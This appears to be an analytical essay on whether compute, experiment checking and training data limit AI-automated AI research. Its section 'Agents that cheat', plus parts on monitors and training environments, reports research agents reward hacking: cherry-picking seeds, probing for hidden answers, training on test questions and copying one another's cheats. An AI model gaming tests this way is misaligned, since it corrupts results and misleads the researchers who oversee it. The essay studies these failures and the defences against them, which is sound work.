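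Testing all 65 changes again would leave about 13 real improvements and 2 false ones. This second round needs far fewer runs than the first, which takes 126,000, or 29 years on one of Karpathy's machines. Using the same 63 baseline runs for every idea would halve the number of runs in the first round. A language model could write the 1,000 proposals in an afternoon, so checking them becomes the bottleneck.

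Better research judgement raises the share of real improvements among the changes that pass the test. If 20% of the proposals helped, the same test would pass 160 real improvements and 40 useless changes. Using too few runs lowers that share. With one run per arm and a rule that keeps whichever arm scores higher, a laboratory would keep about 13 of the 20 real improvements along with 490 useless changes.

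### Fair baselines and unmeasured skills

Repeating a comparison doesn't correct a bias towards one side. Training two models with identical settings can introduce such a bias, because a setting that suits one dataset may not suit another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and Lyu, 2025) shows that minor changes to the settings can change which dataset looks better. Each version could be tuned separately, but trying five learning rates (the learning rate controls how much a model changes at each training step) for each would turn 126 runs into 630. Wang and colleagues instead trained the small models at a lower learning rate than usual, which requires fewer runs. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the resulting comparisons agreed closely with those from fully tuned large models.

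A baseline can also be out of date. In one autonomous run, a research agent set out to beat a record of 215 on a mathematical problem. It took that figure from a 2026 paper, but other agents had already reached 223. The system corrected the target during the run, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) credits an automated audit with preventing a false discovery.

The right baseline changes each time a laboratory accepts an improvement, because improvements overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several well-known improvements separately. Multiplying their individual gains suggested that training would become 21.7 times as efficient, but together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient. The strongest agents in Prime Intellect's experiment allowed for this by retesting their earlier changes after each new one and removing those that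 no longer helped.

Checking for damage to other skills takes less compute, since running a finished model on more benchmarks usually takes far less than training it. The difficulty is knowing what to test. In a recent experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The company rejected methods that lowered scores on a fixed list of abilities, but it acknowledges that the methods it accepted may have harmed abilities that weren't on the list. Some failures are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and others take time for a person to judge.

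### Whether a gain survives at a larger size

A model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on ten times as much text, takes about 100 times as much compute. Comparing two runs at that size takes as much compute as 200 small runs, so a laboratory can't repeat the comparison 63 times. Each large run also takes longer, because each training step depends on the one before and extra chips shorten a run only up to a point.

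Karpathy's "autoresearch" is a well-documented example of a search on a small model followed by a test on a larger one. An agent changed the training code of a model with 12 layers, trained it briefly, and kept each change that improved the validation loss. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That count is weak evidence by itself, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 35 of 700 useless changes. Better evidence comes from a model with 24 layers, where the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy ran the final version five times, and its average score was 0.269, well above GPT-2's.

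The result shows that the 20 changes work as a package, though some may do nothing. Both models were also tiny by commercial standards, and one setting in the same project didn't transfer to a larger model. Karpathy had tuned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with twice as much.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes training choices whose effects reversed from one model to another. An agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to one with 22 million and a harder dataset. Training on blended images had lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but it raised the larger model's by 0.77. The agent rechecked its old settings only when a person prompted it. The dataset also changed, so model size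 may not fully explain the reversal.

Small tests can also miss the most valuable ideas. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested major improvements from that period on small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Much of the rest seems to come from changes whose value grows with compute, above all the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. That figure is uncertain because the largest model Gundlach's team trained had 29 million parameters, but the trend at small sizes is enough to show that a single small test can badly undervalue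 an idea.

Anthropic's research includes one failed transfer and some successful ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the company's April experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones. One of the agents' best methods closed 78% of the gap on a model with 4 billion parameters. On Claude Sonnet 4, in the company's production system, it raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they applied the method badly, and they tried only one way of applying it. In the later experiment on bad behaviour, the agents' methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were designed for, a much smaller jump than the one to Sonnet 4.

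Anthropic also tried skipping the small models by having Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Testing so many methods was practical because the winning method used only about 2,000 training examples. A laboratory can't test 50 new network designs at full size this way, because each would need a full training run.

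### Agents that cheat

All of these checks assume that the agent reports its results honestly. Chan and colleagues say that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that models sometimes reward hack even while mentioning in their written reasoning that they were instructed not to.

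The agents in Anthropic's April experiment found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some trained a model from many seeds, picked the best result and built the next model on it. The best of 20 ordinary runs is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless change can appear to produce a gain almost four times as large as the one that took 63 runs to detect. Other agents extracted the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In PostTrainBench, agents had to turn raw models into useful ones. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that some trained on the test questions or downloaded a model that someone else had already finished.

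Even rare cheating can cause trouble. In the experiment on bad behaviour, an AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. If 2.4% of the 1,000 proposals above came with a successful cheat, they would add 24 false improvements to the 16 real ones. Repeating the same test wouldn't remove them, because the cheat would work every time.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

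Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the code. It caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass, which is a concern for research teams that share findings automatically, as Anthropic's agents did. Removing rejected cheats from the record would probably help. Warnings from honest agents also helped, cutting cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 in one test.

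Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were short programming problems, so the rates may not carry over to research. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. This result doesn't fit Bhavsar's claim that stronger models cheat more.

### Cheaper and safer checks

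The most reliable defence is a test that the agent can't alter. Prime Intellect's earlier agents had abused the number of runs to get past its statistical test, so the company required exactly eight runs, on seeds that the agents couldn't change. A record also had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce only about once in a thousand tries. An AI monitor then produced hundreds of reports and found no cheating. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) adds a permanent card for each experiment, which records the agent's prediction and the outcome in a fixed format. The agent has to record every attempt, so it can't report only the best one.

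AI reviewers can look for what a fixed test misses, and Vaid's reviewer was very accurate at spotting one known type of cheating. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that its monitor caught most attempts to cheat, because they still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models.

Better extrapolation would save the most compute. To compare two methods, researchers train each at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want. If the new method's advantage shrinks as the models grow, they can drop it early. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also cites predictions that failed when the training method changed, and points out that small runs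 alone can't show whether a prediction will hold. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on extrapolation mixed. It seems more reliable for small adjustments to a familiar method than for the new designs that might matter most.

### Why faster kernels should come before new architectures

A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's calculations on a chip. To check whether a new kernel is faster and still correct, an agent runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both, without training a model. Checking a faster way to run trained models is similar, since the agent can measure the speed directly and see whether the answers have changed. Checking a new architecture, or overall network design, requires all the training runs described above.

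Suppose checking a kernel takes ten minutes on one chip and is always accurate. If 2% of 1,000 candidates are real improvements, the laboratory spends about 8 chip-hours on each one it finds. At 63 runs per arm, finding each real improvement to an architecture takes about 127,000 chip-hours, not counting any tests on a larger model. An agent with mediocre ideas can be very useful for kernels but require far too much compute for architectures, so laboratories should be able to automate kernel work first.

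The early evidence fits this prediction. METR (2026) classified 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Four credit an AI agent alongside a person, and three of those involve kernels or how training is spread across chips. METR warns that four is too few to show that agents' ideas differ from people's. A task can also be easy to check and still be hard for agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, usually fail at writing the code that runs finished models.

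If automation does advance fastest where checking takes the fewest resources, progress may become uneven. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could get very good at certain kinds of optimisation without speeding up all algorithmic work, which would weaken the feedback loop. Small improvements can still add up. In the contest METR studied, training became 31 times as fast, and ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21. But over the longer history Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, most of the gain came from a new architecture and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and both showed their full value only in large runs. A kernel that doubles training speed halves the cost of every architecture test, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs or remove the need for large ones.

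## Dividing compute between AI researchers and their experiments

A chip that is training a trial model can't run an AI researcher at the same time. New data centres take years to build, so over a few months a company has a roughly fixed stock of chips for research. Every extra AI researcher therefore leaves less compute for experiments. Having too few AI researchers means that chips go to poorly chosen experiments, while having too many means that they wait for chips to test their ideas on. The best split depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

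### The best split

Let K be the inference compute that runs AI researchers and E the experiment compute, with their total fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ = 1, research output is proportional to

K^a · E^(1−a)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much labour contributes. If x is the share of chips that run AI researchers, output is proportional to x^a · (1−x)^(1−a). This is largest where a/x = (1−a)/(1−x), the point at which one more chip would add the same amount in either use. The solution is x = a.

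In Greenblatt's formula for the pace of software progress, labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, the exponent on labour, a, is 0.55. If AI did all the labour, a company should then use 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers. If people still supplied half of labour's contribution, the exponent on inference would be 0.275 and the best share would be 0.275/(0.275 + 0.45), or 38%. Moderate errors in the split reduce output only a little. With a = 0.5, a company that gave AI researchers 25% of its chips instead of 50% would still get 87% of the best possible output. If it gave them 10%, it would get 60% of that output.

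Now suppose better software lets each AI researcher run on a tenth of the compute. The best split stays the same, so the company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. With a = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

The result is very different if researchers and experiments must be combined in fixed proportions (σ = 0). Suppose a company has 1,100 chips, and each AI researcher needs one chip to run on and one for experiments. The company can support 550 researchers. If each researcher then needs only a tenth of a chip to run on, or 1.1 chips in total, the company can support 1,000, and output rises to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Even if researchers needed no compute to run on, output would only double. This is Amdahl's law again, with chips in place of hours. To get the 1.8-fold increase, the company has to move 450 chips from inference to experiments.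 If it kept the split at 550 and 550, output would not rise, because the experiment chips could still support only 550 researchers.

The constant-elasticity formula covers the other cases. Starting from an even split, a tenfold cut in the compute that each AI researcher needs raises output by as much as making half of researchers' work ten times as fast, but it also changes the best split:

| σ | Rise in output | Best inference share afterwards |
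|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 91% |

When σ is below 1, cheaper AI researchers should get a smaller share of the chips, because experiments are the scarce input.

### How companies have divided their compute

The best-documented split is between final training runs and all other research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went on the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million in R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training compute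 is uncertain, and would be 12.2% without it. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that $4.1 billion went on training models, but the $4.1 billion figure doesn't separate final runs from trials.

The remaining 90% of OpenAI's compute spending covered experiments, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation was smaller than their share of the spending.

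All of this describes a period before agents did much research. For the split between agents and experiments, Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on inference as a share of R&D spending and found none. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months, but it doesn't give the share itself. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.

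Spending on agents gives a rough estimate of their current share of research compute. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October. The average is probably higher, because a few people use far more than the rest. In August, OpenAI put the 90th percentile at over $7,000 a day, more than ten times that month's median, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top users now reach $23,000. If 2,000 researchers average $5,000 each working day, their agents cost $2.5 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. If half of that goes to research, agents take about 10% of research compute, and less if running them costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. The headcount, the average and the half are all guesses, but the estimate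 would have to be several times too low for the true share to reach 38%.

A low share could mean that experiments are the scarce input, that agents still contribute only a small part of the labour, or that the company hasn't finished adjusting. The share's rapid growth doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because agents also became much more capable over those months, which would make a company want more of them at almost any σ.

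Inference's share of R&D spending also affects whether AI acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it does if one more point on Epoch's capability index raises research effort by about 15%. In one of their models, that increase equals inference's share of R&D spending multiplied by γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so inference would have to make up at least half of all R&D spending, including salaries, to reach that threshold. But those estimates are out of date, and the model assumes that companies already divide their budgets optimally.

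There is better evidence that experiment compute is scarce. In August, new security rules restricted where OpenAI could run its Astra model, and within a week the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

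### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the way companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the response gives σ:

ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

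Here E is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by σ%.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

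In the baseline model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that the two are strong substitutes. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's best models. It therefore replaces research compute, E, with E/T, where T is the compute used to train those models. E/T is the number of full-sized training runs that the research compute would be enough for. Adding training compute to the equation to estimate this model lowers σ to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

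The two results differ because the baseline model assumes companies buy calculations, while the frontier model assumes they buy experiments near the size of the largest models. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold. A single calculation then costs a tenth as much, but a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same period, companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the baseline model, that share grows because compute has become cheaper and companies use it in place of people, whereas in the frontier model it grows because experiments have become more expensive and people can't replace them.

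The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that experiments must grow with the largest models. That assumption fits work on new architectures much better than work on kernels, so there may not be a single σ for all AI research.

The frontier result also depends on the weakest part of the data, an assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, every company could afford the same number of full-sized experiments every year, however expensive they became. A company that buys the same number at any price appears unable to replace them with anything else. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong. Their method also implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. An error of constant size wouldn't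 affect the estimate of σ, but one that grew over the years could.

Prices may be a poor guide in any case. A company that is growing as fast as it can absorb new staff won't hire more of them just because wages fall, and since 2022 companies have also bought chips to serve customers. The estimates changed as follows when Whitfill and Wu varied their data:

| Data used | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier model |
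|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row matters most. Readers of an early version had pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If a trial model reaches the same quality with half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many trials. The real price of research compute had therefore fallen faster than chip rental rates suggested, so a given rise in compute per employee was a weaker response to price than it had seemed. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, using an estimate that efficiency doubles every eight months, the baseline σ fell below 1. The frontier estimate barely changed, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments and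 the frontier model by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted results as qualitatively similar, which is generous for the baseline, since it no longer provides evidence of strong substitution.

If σ is 0.89, adding labour could still raise output a great deal, even with experiment compute fixed. If labour and compute start with equal weight, a thousand times as much labour would raise output about 16-fold, and unlimited labour would raise it by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), or roughly 300. But the standard error is 0.10, so σ could plausibly be as low as 0.7, which would lower that limit to about 5, or above 1, which would remove it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

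### Why σ matters for the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ would mean once AI could fully replace human researchers. They write the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A, as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

where F is research effort, which combines experiment compute and labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms let the same inference compute run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A while the number of chips stays fixed.

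If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which earlier research considers possible. If σ is below 1, experiment compute caps F no matter how many AI researchers there are, so growth is explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause explosive growth without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

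This result changes if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. When A doubles, the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so for any σ, F doubles and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. In the example with 1,100 chips, if both the researchers and their experiments needed a tenth of the compute, output would rise tenfold instead of 1.8 times. If the researchers needed a tenth but the experiments needed half, output would rise 3.3 times, because the input that improves more slowly limits the gain.

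### Whether compute has to block acceleration

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argued in 2025 that compute need not stop AI research from accelerating, at least early on. The main evidence for a low σ at the time came from manufacturing plants, and no factory has ever had a thousand times as much labour with the same machines. Davidson also argued that if experiments near the size of the largest models were essential, progress should have slowed as those models grew and companies could run fewer of them, but progress had not slowed. The number of researchers rose over the same period, so extra labour may have made up for scarce compute. That would support Davidson's conclusion, but it doesn't show that a far larger increase in labour would keep working.

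AI researchers may also be faster or more able than people, whereas Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so even if σ is low for the number of researchers, raising their quality could still bring a large gain, provided that AI comes to have better judgement than the people it replaces.

The argument that experiments will need less compute is stronger, but it depends on how a company uses its efficiency gains. Each test takes less compute if the company keeps testing models of a fixed ability, but as much as before if it uses the gains to build more capable models and has to test ideas on those. A company in a race will be tempted to build more capable models, though it could stop scaling for a while if experiments became the main bottleneck. Scaling more slowly would also help, because a company whose final training runs grow more slowly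 than its total stock of chips can run more experiments close to full size.

Algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute, however good its AI researchers are. Gundlach's finding that the largest historical gains from algorithms appeared mainly at large sizes is some evidence for this. But researchers may have found such algorithms because growing compute made them more useful. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that don't need larger training runs.

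A laboratory could measure σ better by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would detect fixed proportions, under which doubling the researchers alone adds nothing, but it would do little to distinguish other values of σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and by 1.47 at σ = 2.58, a difference too small for most managers to judge. With a hundred times the labour, output would rise 2 times and 35 times respectively, but no manager has yet seen a team grow that much without more compute.

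## Human data, feedback and training environments

More compute helps only if a company has something useful to train on. Language models first learn from internet text, which rarely records how someone did a job from start to finish and almost never includes a grade for the result. Companies therefore also pay for expert demonstrations, human ratings and training environments.

A demonstration is a worked example that a model learns to imitate. For example, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Ratings are people's judgements of a model's answers. Usually, a person picks the better of two answers, and a separate model learns to predict these choices so that it can score many more answers. A training environment combines a task, a setting and a grader.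 The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment suppliers for a 2026 Epoch AI FAQ. They concluded that creating good tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck, because without them a company risks wasting much of the compute it uses for reinforcement learning.

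### Building one environment

Suppose a company wants its model to repair research code better. An engineer remembers a bug that made a filter for near-identical web pages delete pages that shared only a standard footer. The engineer writes an instruction for the model to find out why the filter removes too many pages and fix the bug.

The environment is a copy of the project's code from the day before somebody fixed the bug. It sits in a container, a sealed-off space where the model can run programs without affecting anything else. The grader runs the repaired filter on 200 pairs of pages and checks that it removes the duplicates and keeps the rest. Somebody who knows what the filter is for has to decide which pairs count as duplicates.

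The engineer then looks for loopholes. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. The model might find the real fix in later versions of the code left in the project's history, or write a filter that works only on the 200 test pairs. The engineer deletes the history, hides the pairs, runs the model again and reads what it did. One supplier said this takes "many many iterations".

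The engineer also has to set the task's difficulty. Common training methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success if the pass rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if it is 0.1%. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so a second engineer tries to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so companies need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve.

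An agent could plausibly do much of this work, such as setting up the container, generating pages, running the attempts and searching the records for cheating. People still have to choose a task worth learning, decide what counts as a right answer and catch the loopholes that agents miss. They also have to supervise one another. Interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work, partly because contractors may secretly use a language model to do the job.

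### Prices, suppliers and the share of human work

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and $20,000 is rare, according to Barber and Denain. A website replica costs about $20,000, and a replica of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000, but the same replica can be used for many tasks. With 300 tasks, the Slack replica adds $1,000 to the price of each. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a faulty $200 task can waste compute worth twelve times its price.

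Newer reports suggest that the market has grown. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, relays the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates that the main laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026 and that good software engineering tasks now cost five figures. Both are outside estimates, and the budget figure may cover much more than environments. EconoTimes makes this distinction in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The six largest Chinese laboratories reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but nobody has separated out the spending on environments.

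Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, has the best-documented finances. 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a financial document obtained by The Information that shows Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk by one of Mercor's founders, the host put the company's revenue at $2 billion a year, double the level four months earlier. Such figures multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. If June's revenue matched that rate, it made up 27% of the half-year's total, and a single large contract could account for much of the increase.

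Compute still costs far more than training environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Six months of that spending would be about 6% of the $8.9 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Environments are probably a larger share of research spending, since the $8.9 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

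It is harder to establish how much of this work AI does. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of what laboratories spend on data. One clue is that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to human contractors, or roughly $410 million in six months. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, as Riley reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Some researchers expect environments to replace part of the human feedback. But Mercor still forecasts that direct costs, which are now mostly contractors' pay, will take 44% of revenue in 2030, even though it is trying to attract investors and so has an incentive to forecast low costs.

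These accounts leave out what laboratories build for themselves. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories were doing more of the work in-house, both to keep their training plans secret and because they know some subjects, including AI research, better than any supplier. Outsiders therefore know the least about environments for AI research, which matter most to the feedback loop.

Buyers have reasons to distrust suppliers. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that laboratories now test a purchased dataset by training models with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. It also relays claims that some suppliers pay experts to put their names to synthetic data. Even careful work contains errors. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the coding test built from real bug reports. People had screened its tasks for quality, but a check of 138 of them found substantial problems in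 59.4%.

### Why code and mathematics need fewer people

Automatic grading saves a great deal of human time. If a model makes 128 attempts at a task, a program may score them all within minutes. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 21 hours, and training involves thousands of tasks. Math tasks require only problems with answers that a program can check, without a separate environment. Coding tasks require a container and some tests, and the internet already holds a vast amount of real code to learn from.

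Other work has no such grader. Many repairs to the web-page filter would pass the test, but some would be easier to maintain, and a program can't easily tell which. Companies can have a language model grade the work against an expert's criteria, so that people only have to write the criteria and check the grades. That works less well for research judgement, because experts disagree about what makes a good answer. Mathematics tasks are a poor substitute, since one supplier told Barber and Denain that they don't transfer well to other abilities.

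### Whether the supply of data will limit progress

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People don't write fast enough to keep up with the growth in training runs. Expert demonstrations may also become less useful once models surpass the experts.

The counterargument is that models can increasingly produce their own data. In mathematics and coding, they generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Forethought points out that progress continued at the same pace in 2025, even though good internet text was already running short, because reinforcement learning compensated for the shortage. It also argues that better algorithms reduce the need for data as well as compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

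Forethought acknowledges a weakness in that last argument. Much of the progress that researchers measure as better algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge that makes this case. They suspect that filtering internet text gives a one-time gain, while data for later training can keep improving. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, adds that improving data is messy research. In one project, a small set of synthetic examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which nobody could have found by optimising a single score.

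So far, companies have improved their training data largely by collecting skilled people's knowledge. Once models surpass those people, AI will have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by inventing problems that are easier to check than to solve. A technique that AI has just invented will also lack the large body of human tutorials and code from which today's models learned about the transformer. AI could write this material, but purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix of synthetic and human data.

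Forethought expects these problems to slow AI research without stopping it from accelerating, because they would delay each generation of AI by roughly the same proportion. If three generations would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, a 50% delay makes them take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, so each is still shorter than the last. This depends on the proportion staying constant. If the 1.5-fold multiplier instead grew by a third with each generation, all three would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process, but this is a judgement that nobody has tested by measurement.

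### Narrow and broad capabilities

Data may run short in some fields and not in others, which matters because the feedback loop doesn't need every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore get better at making AI at an accelerating rate while its usefulness in hospitals or construction firms improved at the same pace as before.

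A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises broad capabilities by some percentage. If efficiency starts growing twice as fast but this percentage halves, broad capabilities improve no faster than before. The percentage could fall if scaling alone makes AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, while other work depends on data that nobody has collected.

Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification. The narrow group probably includes most things that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, which have economic value of their own. Narrow progress could also help with other tasks. For example, an AI system that is only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help everywhere.

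### Whether general ability has to wait for the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such a spillover won't come from inside a data centre. Reed observes that models become good at what they can practise. The internet contains the work itself for coding, but only descriptions and advice for most other jobs. Reed compares learning a job from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

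Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, because isolated AI researchers couldn't tell whether success in a simulated restaurant meant success in a real one. Reed also suggests, more speculatively, that people reveal what they want only through their choices, so some data won't exist until someone offers them a product. Developing general ability would then require slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

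The way companies train models today lends this some support. Mechanize describes a training environment as a week's work by one engineer on one observed failure, and Reed asks whether companies will reach superintelligence one such repair at a time. Interconnects reports that laboratories commonly pay for training data that looks almost identical to popular benchmarks, so rising scores on those benchmarks are poor evidence that a model's skills carry over to other tasks.

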